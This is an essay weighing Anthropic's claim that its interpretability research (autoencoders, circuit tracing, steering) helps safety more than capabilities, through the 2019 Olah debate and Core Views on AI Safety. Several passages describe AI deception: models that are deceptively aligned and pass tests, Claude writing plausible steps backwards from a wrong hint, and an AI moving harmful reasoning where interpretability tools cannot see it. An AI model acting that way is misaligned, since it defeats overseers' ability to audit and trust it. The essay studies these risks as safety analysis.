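# Anthropic's public case that its interpretability research does more for safety than for AI capabilities

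## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. It is needed because developers don't write the rules a language model uses to answer questions. They choose a general design and a large body of text, and an automatic training process adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody can tell how the model works by reading those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model into steps a person can understand.

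Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has treated interpretability research as central since its founding and describes it on its *Research* page as "a foundation for AI safety". Chris Olah, a co-founder, began one of the first systematic attempts to analyze the internal workings of neural networks at Google and continued it at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, another co-founder, is Anthropic's chief executive.

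Anthropic argues that interpretability research does more for safety than for capabilities, meaning how well a model performs tasks in general, whether or not it behaves safely. A tool that shows why a model fails can help engineers make the model safer, but it can also help them make it more capable. Capability spillover is an increase in capabilities, anywhere in the field, caused by research done for safety. Judging Anthropic's claim requires some understanding of what the tools do, but deciding what "more" means is harder.

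### How researchers trace a single answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have memorized a similar sentence from its training text, or it may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both processes give the same output, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

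Researchers looking for concepts inside a language model can start with its neurons, small units that each produce one number as text passes through the model's layers. In image models, researchers had found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels, and could see how the car neuron drew on the wheel neuron. In language models, a few neurons made sense, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts", Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic adopted an explanation called superposition, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. This is possible because a space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles, and concepts stored along those directions interfere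 with each other only a little.

On this view the thing to look for is a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the first one's activity. If x is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at some point, the autoencoder computes

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are numbers learned in training, g typically turns every negative value into zero, and f is a much longer list than x. The autoencoder then has to rebuild x from f while keeping nearly all of f at zero. That pressure pushes each entry of f towards standing for one recognizable thing. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

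For the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the work of the neurons across all the layers at once. They then drew a graph of which features drive which. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". A connected group of features like this, which carries out a step of the computation, is called a circuit. The graph also showed a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so both of the original guesses were partly right.

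The graph describes the imitation, however, and the imitation is imperfect. To check it against Claude itself the researchers used steering, which means changing a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening a feature or direction inside it. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features produced answers that weren't capitals. Then they recorded the "California" features from the same question about Oakland and put them in place of the "Texas" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence that the Texas step does real work. (The best-known case of steering is sillier: Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.)

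The researchers acknowledge that they chose to present successful cases, such as the Dallas example. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only a few dozen words.

### The same diagnosis, put to two uses

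Models often get two-step questions wrong, and tracing can suggest why. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that a model usually settles the first step (Dallas to Texas) in its lower layers and the second (Texas to Austin) in its upper ones. They suspected that in failures the model reaches "Texas" too late, at layers that no longer hold the knowledge needed to get from there to "Austin". When they fed the model's internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one, giving it another pass through the layers that do hold that knowledge, it often produced the right answer. They also suggested that the fault might be inherent in the transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, which gives engineers a clear hint about what to improve.

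Other researchers have disputed the explanation. *Back Attention* (2025) agrees with it in part, but also blames interference, in which the intermediate answer ("Texas") crowds out the final one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) accepts that feeding late states back improves answers, but attributes the gain to stronger early recall of the final answer. A repair only has to raise the score, as this one did before anyone had settled why, whereas an assurance that a model has no hidden goal is worth little unless the explanation behind it is correct. If this difference holds generally, capability uses of interpretability could arrive sooner than safety uses, and with less understanding.

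In a more recent example, edits to a small model made it more useful, but they seem to have removed a fault and added little mathematical ability. Franzen's *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026) reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to study an open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and edit its weights directly. Changing about 0.016% of the weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the unedited model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. With its long-form reasoning switched off, which is the default setting, it already scores 44–52%, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). On a Google model that rarely loops, the edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

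The safety use relies on the same methods. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem and a wrong hint about the answer, and the model wrote plausible steps leading to the hinted figure. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Someone who read only the written steps might well have believed them.

### What changed in 2026: neurons look more readable

The belief that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts did much to justify sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic has now published work that revises it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) re-examines three objections to interpreting neurons: that a neuron activates on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Earlier work mostly studied what makes a neuron activate, while Shone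 and Dunlap also studied what it then contributes to the output. One neuron activates both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

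That neuron comes from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model made by Meta, so the result is weaker evidence about Claude than a reader might assume from the publisher's name. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found the Dallas circuit in this model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced the question through Llama's ordinary neurons, without an autoencoder. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude. Steering each group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer.

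Researchers still dispute how far the revision goes. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concede that some neurons mix unrelated roles. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, compared 23 open models and found that bigger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does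 not expect superposition in the neurons but expects something like it in the running total of activity that layers pass to one another.

Studying a model through its neurons costs less than using an autoencoder, because the neurons come with the model and an autoencoder has to be trained. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained tools do, and that they help an auditor find hidden behaviors. If the findings hold up, looking inside a model becomes cheaper for safety auditors, and also for anyone else with the weights who wants to improve the model's scores.

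### Three meanings of "net safety-positive"

The claim that interpretability research is good for safety on balance could mean three things. The first, "net safety-positive" in the strict sense, is that the world is safer with the research than it would have been without it, after counting the harm from faster AI progress. The second, differential progress, is that the research makes methods for controlling AI advance faster relative to AI itself than they otherwise would. The third is that the next dollar does more good in interpretability than anywhere else a funder might put it.

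People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true while another is false. In an invented example, very powerful AI is due in 60 months and reliable methods for checking it are due in 72, so the checks will come 12 months late. A research program brings the checks forward by six months, but its findings also help developers, and the AI arrives two months sooner. The checks are now due in month 66 and the AI in month 58, so safety has gained on capabilities by narrowing the gap from 12 months to eight.

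Whether the world is safer depends on who else needed the two lost months. Legislatures, security teams and other safety researchers all have less time, and the program did nothing to speed up their work. If the narrower gap lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points and the lost time raises it by three, differential progress holds but the world is more dangerous. If the lost time raises it by only one point, the world is a point safer and the research is net safety-positive. The research would then pass the strict test, but it would still fail the next-dollar test if spending the same money on protecting models from theft would have cut the risk by two points without speeding anything up.

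Anthropic's own wording fits more than one of these claims. Amodei writes of a "race between interpretability and model intelligence", which is about relative speed, and urges rival companies to "allocate more resources", which is closer to a claim about what an additional dollar would achieve. Writers also differ in which effects they weigh. Arora and colleagues judge their neuron work beneficial "on balance", but the harm they weigh is that someone might use the tool to draw harmful outputs from a model, and they don't consider faster AI progress.

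### How spillover can happen

In the most familiar route, an outside engineer reads a published finding and uses it to build a better model, as could happen with the work on two-step questions.

Anthropic can use interpretability findings to improve its own models without publishing them. Its interpretability team has become more closely involved in making Claude, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year away from the long-term goal of understanding networks completely. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help safety within 18 months, including catching misbehavior as it happens in training and deployment. Although the purpose is safety, a team that traces an unwanted behavior to its cause in training also learns something about how to train a better product. Keeping the findings secret doesn't prevent this, and may even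 give the company a larger private advantage.

Interpretability can also bring in revenue that pays for larger models. Some customers can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Amodei's example is mortgage lending, where the law requires an explanation, and he writes in the essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such markets.

Recruitment is the hardest route to measure. Both Amodei's essay and Anthropic's summary of the Dallas work advertise open jobs. Some researchers who would hesitate to join a company building ever more powerful AI may still join one to work on AI safety, and they may attract colleagues who work on capabilities. Revenue and recruitment could speed up AI development even if no interpretability finding ever improved a model, so checking new model designs for ideas borrowed from interpretability would miss both.

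Anthropic's case is spread across four sources. The earliest is a 2019 account of Olah's views, which another researcher wrote before the company existed. The others are the March 2023 post "Core Views on AI Safety", Olah's replies to questions about that post, and Amodei's 2025 essay.

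## 2019: the first public weighing of faster AI progress against safety

The earliest public version of the argument is secondhand. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, posted on November 1, 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described how Olah thought interpretability would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Olah then led OpenAI's Clarity team and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation of many conversations, but Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Olah gave much of the credit for the ideas to a wider circle around Distill, an online journal he had founded, and added that some of those people would disagree about safety. The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah believed at the time, but weaker evidence of what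 Anthropic later decided.

### What interpretability was supposed to be good for

Hubinger's post lists four benefits in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Before releasing a model, developers would use interpretability tools to see what it had learned. If it had learned something dangerous, they would throw the model away and try again. The Clarity team measured its progress at auditing with a game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to work out the change from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger wrote that auditing should help quite a lot as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

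Olah next discussed deliberate design, which means improving models by understanding why they work. Most researchers in 2019 instead tried many techniques and kept whatever raised the score on a standard test. Olah thought that people who understood why a model worked would also know more about how it could fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change, and used bridges as an analogy. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge. After seeing an engineer analyze a bridge's structure, that person would notice when such an analysis was missing.

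The third benefit was feedback on process, meaning developers could train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Olah and co-authors had warned in an earlier article that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the researchers' interface while fooling them. If auditors rely on the same interface, pursuing this benefit makes auditing less reliable. The last idea was "microscope AI", a model that people would never allow to act in the world and would use only to study what it had learned. Olah conceded that such systems would probably lose out to AI that acts.

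### The bet

Hubinger then says that this work probably speeds up capabilities. Olah agreed that this was a downside but was "willing to bet that the positives outweigh the negatives". The reasoning depends on a competition between deliberate design and automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program generates many network designs, tests them and keeps those that score best.

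If deliberate design wins, capabilities advance faster, but the people building models understand them better. Olah expected that understanding to help a great deal with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If automated search wins, engineers have little use for interpretability when they build models, so the research does little to speed up capabilities, but auditors still benefit from it. On this account, interpretability can do serious harm through acceleration only if it also brings a large benefit.

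Some algebra makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Let G be the benefit from auditing, p the chance that deliberate design wins, A the alignment benefit if it does, and H the harm from faster progress in that case. The research is worth G + A − H if deliberate design wins and G if it loses, so

expected value = p(G + A − H) + (1 − p)G = G + p(A − H)

Neither Hubinger nor Olah put numbers on these quantities. If A is larger than H, the research is worthwhile whatever p is. If H is larger, the auditing benefit, G, has to exceed the expected loss. Suppose G = 2 and A − H = −5. The expected value is then 2 − 5p, which is positive only if p, the chance that deliberate design wins, is below 0.4. The expected value is 1.5 if that chance is one in ten and −2 if it is eight in ten.

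So the more useful interpretability is for designing models, the more the case depends on A exceeding H. Hubinger reports that Olah expected the upside to outweigh the downside. The support for this is the bridge analogy and the general idea that people who understand a system can better foresee its failures. That gives a reason to think A is positive, but it is little help in estimating the size of H, which has to include the time lost for every other kind of preparation.

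The formula also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it treats G and p as separate. Better tools would probably raise both. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a critique of the field, warns that interpretability that succeeded for safety could also help capabilities. If A − H stays at −5 and weak tools give G = 2 and p = 0.3, the research is worth 0.5. If stronger tools raise G to 3 and p to 0.7, the auditors are better off, but the value of the research falls to −0.5.

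### Why Olah wasn't worried yet

In the comments, Olah gave a more cautious defense. Olah argued that neural architecture search and the ordinary methods of the day were "formidable competitors", and that deliberate design would need a lot of progress before it could seriously compete with them. Olah therefore expected interpretability to produce benefits well before it sped up capabilities, and thought it had already produced some. Olah would be "a bit more cautious about this type of argumentation" if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities.

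This defense relies on p being small for now, whereas the post's argument relies on A being larger than H. The two are in some tension, because someone who was sure that A exceeded H would welcome signs of acceleration, which would suggest that the better-understood kind of AI was on its way. Olah's condition makes more sense if A might be smaller than H or the argument might have some other flaw.

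Nobody can observe A − H, but people can at least check whether new model designs use interpretability findings, and from 2022 onwards some did. The condition is loose, though, because Olah didn't say how much acceleration would count or what the extra caution would involve. By 2023 he was describing a stricter rule, under which Anthropic weighed each release separately and treated no research area as entirely safe to publish.

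Olah also named the best candidate so far for a capabilities success, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). Many networks that generated images were leaving a faint checkerboard pattern on them. The paper traced the pattern to deconvolution, an operation that enlarges an image by letting each point of the small version paint a square on the large one. If the width of the squares isn't a multiple of the spacing between them, they overlap unevenly. With squares three pixels wide placed every two pixels, some pixels along a line get paint from two squares and their neighbors from only one. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels get four times as many contributions as others. The checkerboard disappeared when Odena and colleagues resized the image first and then applied an ordinary convolution, a layer that computes each pixel from the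 pixels around it.

Olah was struck that this had done less for benchmark scores than for getting models to do what people intended. The article itself is a little less reassuring, since it promises forthcoming Google papers in which the technique would contribute to state-of-the-art results. Odena and colleagues also saw the pattern in images from untrained networks, and suggested that engineers might learn a lot about good design without the slow cycle of training models, which would be a way to speed up capabilities research. The example is also an odd one for interpretability, because the explanation came mostly from the arithmetic of a network's design and hardly at all from what a trained network had learned.

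### Two kinds of understanding

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought the discussion conflated two kinds of understanding. The first is understanding the weights and activity of a particular trained model, which Byrnes considered great for safety. The second is understanding why a given design or training method works well, which does a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. Neural architecture search competes only with the second. Byrnes expected researchers to make progress on the second by default, while the first might not happen unless people like Olah kept pushing for it.

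A safety team could work on the first kind and cause little acceleration if the two kinds could be kept apart, but Olah said many people expect the first to lead to the second. In most machine learning experiments, researchers learn only whether the model's error went up or down from a baseline, which is one or two bits of information. Someone who understood the resulting model could learn far more from the same experiment. For example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1, an image classifier, all form in one place, which suggests where to add neurons to improve the model's detection of curvature.

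Olah acknowledged that this had achieved little. The team had spent a good while thinking about the model and come away with one hint about where extra neurons might help, while somebody else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. This supports the view that p was small in 2019. It doesn't show that p would stay small, because the hint could well have been correct and the main obstacle was how long it took to find.

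In 2018 Olah had interviewed researchers at leading groups and asked what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. The interviews were informal, with people Olah respected, and Olah gave no numbers. Olah concluded that the field would grow much faster once interpretability could do this, "but that's also the point at which it helps capabilities". More researchers should mean better auditing tools, but a good way to attract them is to make interpretability useful for improving capabilities, which is what worries safety researchers.

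The hope of replacing trial and error continued after the 2019 discussion. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes replacing "guess-and-check" training with training that researchers guide by looking at what the model is learning from each example. Goodfire also complains that ordinary training discards most of the information in human feedback, which is close to Olah's point about one or two bits.

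### Partial understanding may be the dangerous kind

Ray Arnold, who posts as Raemon, was suspicious of the two-branch argument because it seemed so clever. Arnold imagined a world in which developers can reach general intelligence with designs they understand moderately well, but not with models they don't understand at all. Those designs might still be too unreliable to align. In that world, deliberate design produces general intelligence and brings the harm H, but very little of the benefit A.

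Hubinger replied that developers could probably build AGI without understanding how it works, even if that proved much harder, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque methods were already quite powerful. Hubinger also described many paths to AGI, some shorter and some easier to align than others, and argued that interpretability opens up paths that are easier to align. Even if everyone took the fastest path without considering safety, Hubinger thought interpretability would still help if it had made that path safer.

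That is a fair answer to the worry that opaque methods would otherwise have failed. The part about roads is less convincing because it covers how safe the road is but omits the downside of arriving sooner. Hubinger also thought it unclear how much interpretability would raise the chance of alignment, so A remains as uncertain as before.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, thought the argument seemed clever only to people who divide all research into capabilities and safety. In most engineering, he argued, people build useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. Things thrown together at random either fail or have side effects. On this view, it's plainly good for people to understand AI better, even if AGI comes sooner. Arnold's worry needs extra assumptions about a dangerous middle zone and where the field stands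 relative to it, and Shah gave less weight to an argument the more such assumptions it needed.

Shah added that the worry seems to prove too much. It implies that if developers must pass through a stage where AI is capable but unsafe, they will die there without solving alignment. Their best plans would then be to race through that stage, or to work in secret until someone knows how to build AI that is both capable and safe. But secrecy isn't an absurd plan for a company that can choose what to publish, so the worry may be an argument for withholding some findings. Arnold still put a moderate probability on partial understanding being worse than none.

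### Useful and secure are different things

Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, turned a reply into a separate post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). The post disputes the assumption that better understanding brings a matching increase in safety. For example, a prison might use prisoners for work around its buildings. If the guards begin watching one office block, rewarding good work and punishing plots there, they get better work from the prisoners, but anyone planning a tunnel can dig it from the next block. The added transparency makes the prisoners more useful without making the prison more secure.

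Pace thought an advanced AI could be like those prisoners. If it has aims that its developers don't share, tools that reveal some of its reasoning may only move the harmful reasoning to where nobody can read it. In a summary of the post, Shah pointed out that training with the tools could make this worse by selecting for models whose bad reasoning is the kind the tools miss. Pace's argument lowers A, since deliberate design could give developers better products without making them safer. It also lowers G, at least for models that can hide things, which are the models where auditing matters most.

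Shah agreed that people would need security against a powerful adversary but thought they should avoid building one. Developers could try to build systems whose goal is to help, and could hold back from making them too powerful if that failed. A detector for early signs of trouble would then need a very low failure rate, but it wouldn't have to withstand an opponent working against it. Shah acknowledged assuming that AI would improve continuously, and would be much less optimistic if capabilities could jump. The prison analogy is also limited because prisoners arrive with plans to escape, whereas developers have some influence over a model's goals.

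### Would auditing work at all?

Every version of the formula so far has assumed that G is positive. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, accepted auditing as a good reason to work on interpretability but thought the strongest objection was that people might not be able to understand powerful AI systems. Hubinger's post had already addressed this objection with a graph by Olah. It shows models becoming harder to interpret as they grow beyond the very simplest, then easier as they form clearer concepts, and harder again beyond human level as those concepts become alien. The evidence was that better image classifiers seemed to have more recognizable concepts.

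Filan found this weak. Researchers could recognize a concept without knowing how the network constructed it, and the Clarity team's newer work involved inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which Filan didn't expect to scale. An outsider would have to take the researchers' optimism largely on trust. Olah later told readers not to take the graph too seriously, because he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition". These doubts matter because the argument depends on G when H is larger than A. If auditing fails on powerful models, G falls towards zero and only p(A − H) remains, so the research does harm at any value of p unless A exceeds H.

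### A third possibility: theory that speeds up the search

Another commenter questioned whether deliberate design and automated search are rivals. In this account, some researchers are mostly theorists, who explain why models work, and others are mostly experimenters, who try things and keep what scores well. Interpretability helps the theorists, whose explanations improve everyone's understanding of current models. But experimenters can also use those explanations to rule out many designs and search the rest faster. They soon produce better models by trial and error, and nobody understands the new ones, so the field is about as ignorant of its best models as it was before.

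In this case the research speeds up capabilities without any shift to deliberate design, so the harm comes without A to offset it. If q is the chance of this outcome and h the harm it does, the expected value becomes

G + p(A − H) − qh

Even if A equals H, the research can now do more harm than good. For example, it is worth −0.5 when G = 2, q = 0.5 and h = 5. Olah's own example fits this pattern, because an experimenter could take the hint about curvature neurons and start the search there. The 2026 experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen's weights also fits, because it combined automation with looking inside the model. The two-branch argument of 2019 had left out that combination.

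## March 2023: what Core Views on AI Safety says about interpretability's risks

The 2019 argument was Olah's, as another researcher understood it. Anthropic gave its own account of its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). One stated goal is to "differentially accelerate this safety work", meaning to speed it up relative to capabilities work. Anthropic doesn't try to show that the world ends up safer overall, which is a stricter claim.

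"Core Views on AI Safety" explains at length why interpretability would be valuable. Elsewhere it warns that safety research can speed up dangerous technology, but it never discusses whether interpretability findings could help people build more capable models.

### Research sorted by its aim

Anthropic sorts its projects into three areas. Capabilities research is "aimed at making AI systems generally better at any sort of task", and the company generally doesn't publish it, to avoid speeding up progress. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment science studies whether models really are aligned and how well those training methods work. Anthropic puts mechanistic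 interpretability in this third area, along with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

This scheme classifies research by its intended purpose, so it can miss effects that safety work has on capabilities. Anthropic accepts some overlap with capabilities in alignment capabilities research. It counts RLHF as safety research despite its economic value, partly because later safety methods grew out of it.

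Core Views on AI Safety does not say that alignment science could also advance AI capabilities, although one of its examples suggests that it could. The interpretability team had found "a mechanism that seems to drive a significant fraction of in-context learning", which is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the text in front of it. Anthropic cites this as a sign that reverse-engineering language models is feasible. The finding also partly explains one of the most useful things language models do, so anyone designing a new model would want to know it.

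### What the warning is about

Core Views on AI Safety says Anthropic must try hard to avoid "a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". This warning is easy to quote out of context. It comes from a passage about frontier models, the most advanced ones at a given time. If safety research needs such models, a company doing that research must be able to work with them, which may bring dangerous systems into use sooner. But if the company is too cautious, the researchers who care most about safety will be studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic calls managing these two risks a "balancing act".

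The danger described in that passage comes from building and releasing models, whatever researchers later find inside them. Anthropic would face the same trade-off if it had no interpretability team and only did red-teaming. So the warning isn't an admission that interpretability speeds up capabilities, or evidence that Anthropic had considered the question and decided the spillover was small.

Anthropic calls mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet", by which it means that the work might fail. Olah explained in a comment that it "may very well not succeed in time to matter".

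Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic says that its researchers deliberately train small models to have dangerous traits in order to study deception. It says that doing this with more capable models would carry obvious risks, and that it doesn't plan to do it with models that could cause serious harm. The post has no similar discussion of the risks of interpretability research. That may only be because there was little spillover into capabilities to discuss in early 2023, since Olah had acknowledged in 2019 that looking inside models had done little to improve them.

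### What interpretability would add

Anthropic's positive case starts from a weakness of testing. Suppose its other safety research produces models that behave properly even in very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Those models might be aligned, or they might be deceptively aligned, meaning that they play along with the tests while having other aims. The test results would look the same whether the truth was very good news or extremely bad news. Anthropic says that telling the two cases apart is "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

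Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the problem clearer. The evidence multiplies the odds that a model is deceptive by

P(evidence | deceptive) / P(evidence | aligned)

If both kinds of model pass a test nearly every time, this ratio is close to one and passing is almost no evidence either way. Interpretability helps if it finds something in deceptive models that it rarely finds in aligned ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be deceptive or aligned, and that a tool flags 40% of deceptive models and 5% of aligned ones. A flag then raises the chance of deception from 50% to 89%, but a clean result lowers it only to 39%. The tool would have to catch about 99% of deceptive models for a clean result to lower the chance to 1%.

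Anthropic compares the goal of its interpretability research to a code review, in which programmers read through software looking for faults. It hopes that auditors could either find unsafe parts of a model or "provide strong guarantees of safety". A guarantee would require an extremely good tool, though a mediocre one might be enough to justify an alarm. A commenter on Anthropic's version of the post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, doubted that examining a model after training could ever provide a guarantee. The commenter argued that a deployed model can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so developers would have to keep monitoring it.

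The claim that other approaches can hardly help also seems too strong given Olah's comments in the same thread. Olah suggested that models might try to deceive people before they are any good at it, so researchers could catch the attempts in smaller models or early in a large model's training. Researchers could also deliberately weaken supervision to see whether misalignment develops in models too weak to be dangerous. Olah called these ideas preliminary. If they work, other methods could also do what interpretability is meant to do best, and it would be harder to argue that additional funding should go to interpretability.

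Anthropic expects better detection to improve training too, because researchers who can recognize bad behavior are more likely to find training methods that avoid it. One LessWrong reader preferred not to call interpretability research "alignment work", writing, "Observing properties doesn't automatically get you good properties." That is a fair point, and it leaves the size of the alignment benefit about as uncertain as it was in the 2019 argument.

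### Three scenarios

How much all this is worth depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic describes three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. Better ways of examining models would mainly show that they are safe, and much less depends on the research.
- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. At the harder end of this range, Anthropic says, succeeding at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet".
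- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Interpretability would help to provide evidence strong enough to persuade the world to stop.

Olah wrote that the interpretability work was "deliberately targeted" at gaps in Anthropic's preparation for pessimistic scenarios, where the main goal is to recognize that the scenario is pessimistic. At the time, Anthropic's research as a whole focused more on optimistic scenarios.

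The harm from faster AI progress would also depend on the scenario, but Anthropic doesn't work through how. If existing safety methods are enough, getting advanced AI a few months early may do more good than harm. If alignment is unsolvable, governments would need those months to hear the warning, decide whether to believe it, and act. Evidence from interpretability would matter a great deal in that scenario, but so would any time lost because interpretability research sped up capabilities.

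### Can an even spread justify anything?

When a LessWrong reader asked in the thread under Anthropic's post how likely the company thought each scenario was, Olah declined to give an official answer. He said that some staff were very pessimistic and others optimistic, and that views within the company averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", or roughly equal weight on each. There were plausible stories for many outcomes, he explained, and no real evidence yet for favoring one over another. He didn't want readers to take this as complacency, and wrote that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying" and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

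One critic replied that an even spread across the scenarios could mean that Anthropic takes every view seriously or, read uncharitably, that it has left itself enough "wiggle room" to defend building larger models against any objection by appealing to a different scenario each time. Anthropic could argue that building them is fine if alignment is easy, that safety researchers need to study them if it is moderately hard, and that researchers need them to prove alignment is impossible if that is the case.

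The same problem affects the case for interpretability. Suppose the research has a value of 0 in optimistic scenarios, +3 in intermediate ones and −3 in pessimistic ones, where the lost time does more harm than the evidence does good. The total is zero with equal weights, +0.75 if the intermediate scenario gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, and −0.75 if the pessimistic scenario gets half instead. Anthropic's post doesn't specify the weights or values precisely enough to show whether the total is positive or negative.

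I don't-know odds are reasonable for people who have little evidence, and Olah was at least open about having little.

 

But equal weights don't settle what to do unless someone also says how good or bad each outcome would be and what evidence would change the weights. Anthropic does set one rule that limits its freedom, to act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't, but it doesn't define "sufficient". The critic also complained that Anthropic had said little about how sounding the alarm would work and had made no binding commitments about it.

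Another commenter objected to Olah's reason for concentrating on the easier scenarios. Olah had argued that this was the most efficient choice at the time because it might raise the chance of things going well from, say, 20% to 30%. The commenter pointed out that organizations make errors when they estimate how difficult alignment is. The most optimistic ones will be the most willing to accept faster AI progress in exchange for safety research, so the decision to go ahead falls to whichever organization most underestimates the difficulty. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, and it applies to publishing a finding as much as to building a model.

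### Why Anthropic says it has to build the models

Anthropic gives several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how well those methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of the danger.

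In a footnote, Anthropic adds that interpretability research needs more than access through an API, the interface customers use to send prompts and receive answers. This is right because tracing a circuit means recording and changing numbers inside the model. But Anthropic then concludes that it has to develop AI systems itself, which doesn't follow. Researchers can study any model whose weights are available, as Anthropic's own did with Meta's Llama in 2026, and a developer could give outside researchers access to a private one. The argument also needs the premise that nobody else would let safety researchers study the internals of the most advanced models, which is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't defend it. The interpretability successes it cites came from image models and small language models, so the need for frontier models was a forecast about later work.

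If the forecast is right, interpretability depends on capabilities research even if no one ever uses an interpretability finding to design a new model. Anthropic says its capabilities work "generates and improves on the models that we investigate". When interpretability is one of the reasons for building a frontier model, it is partly responsible for the acceleration that the model causes. Its share of the responsibility is small if Anthropic would have built the model anyway, and large if the safety case persuaded Anthropic's founders, staff or funders to go ahead.

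In notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak found the post unpersuasive, partly because it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they will resist it needs extended justification. Matuschak also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers.

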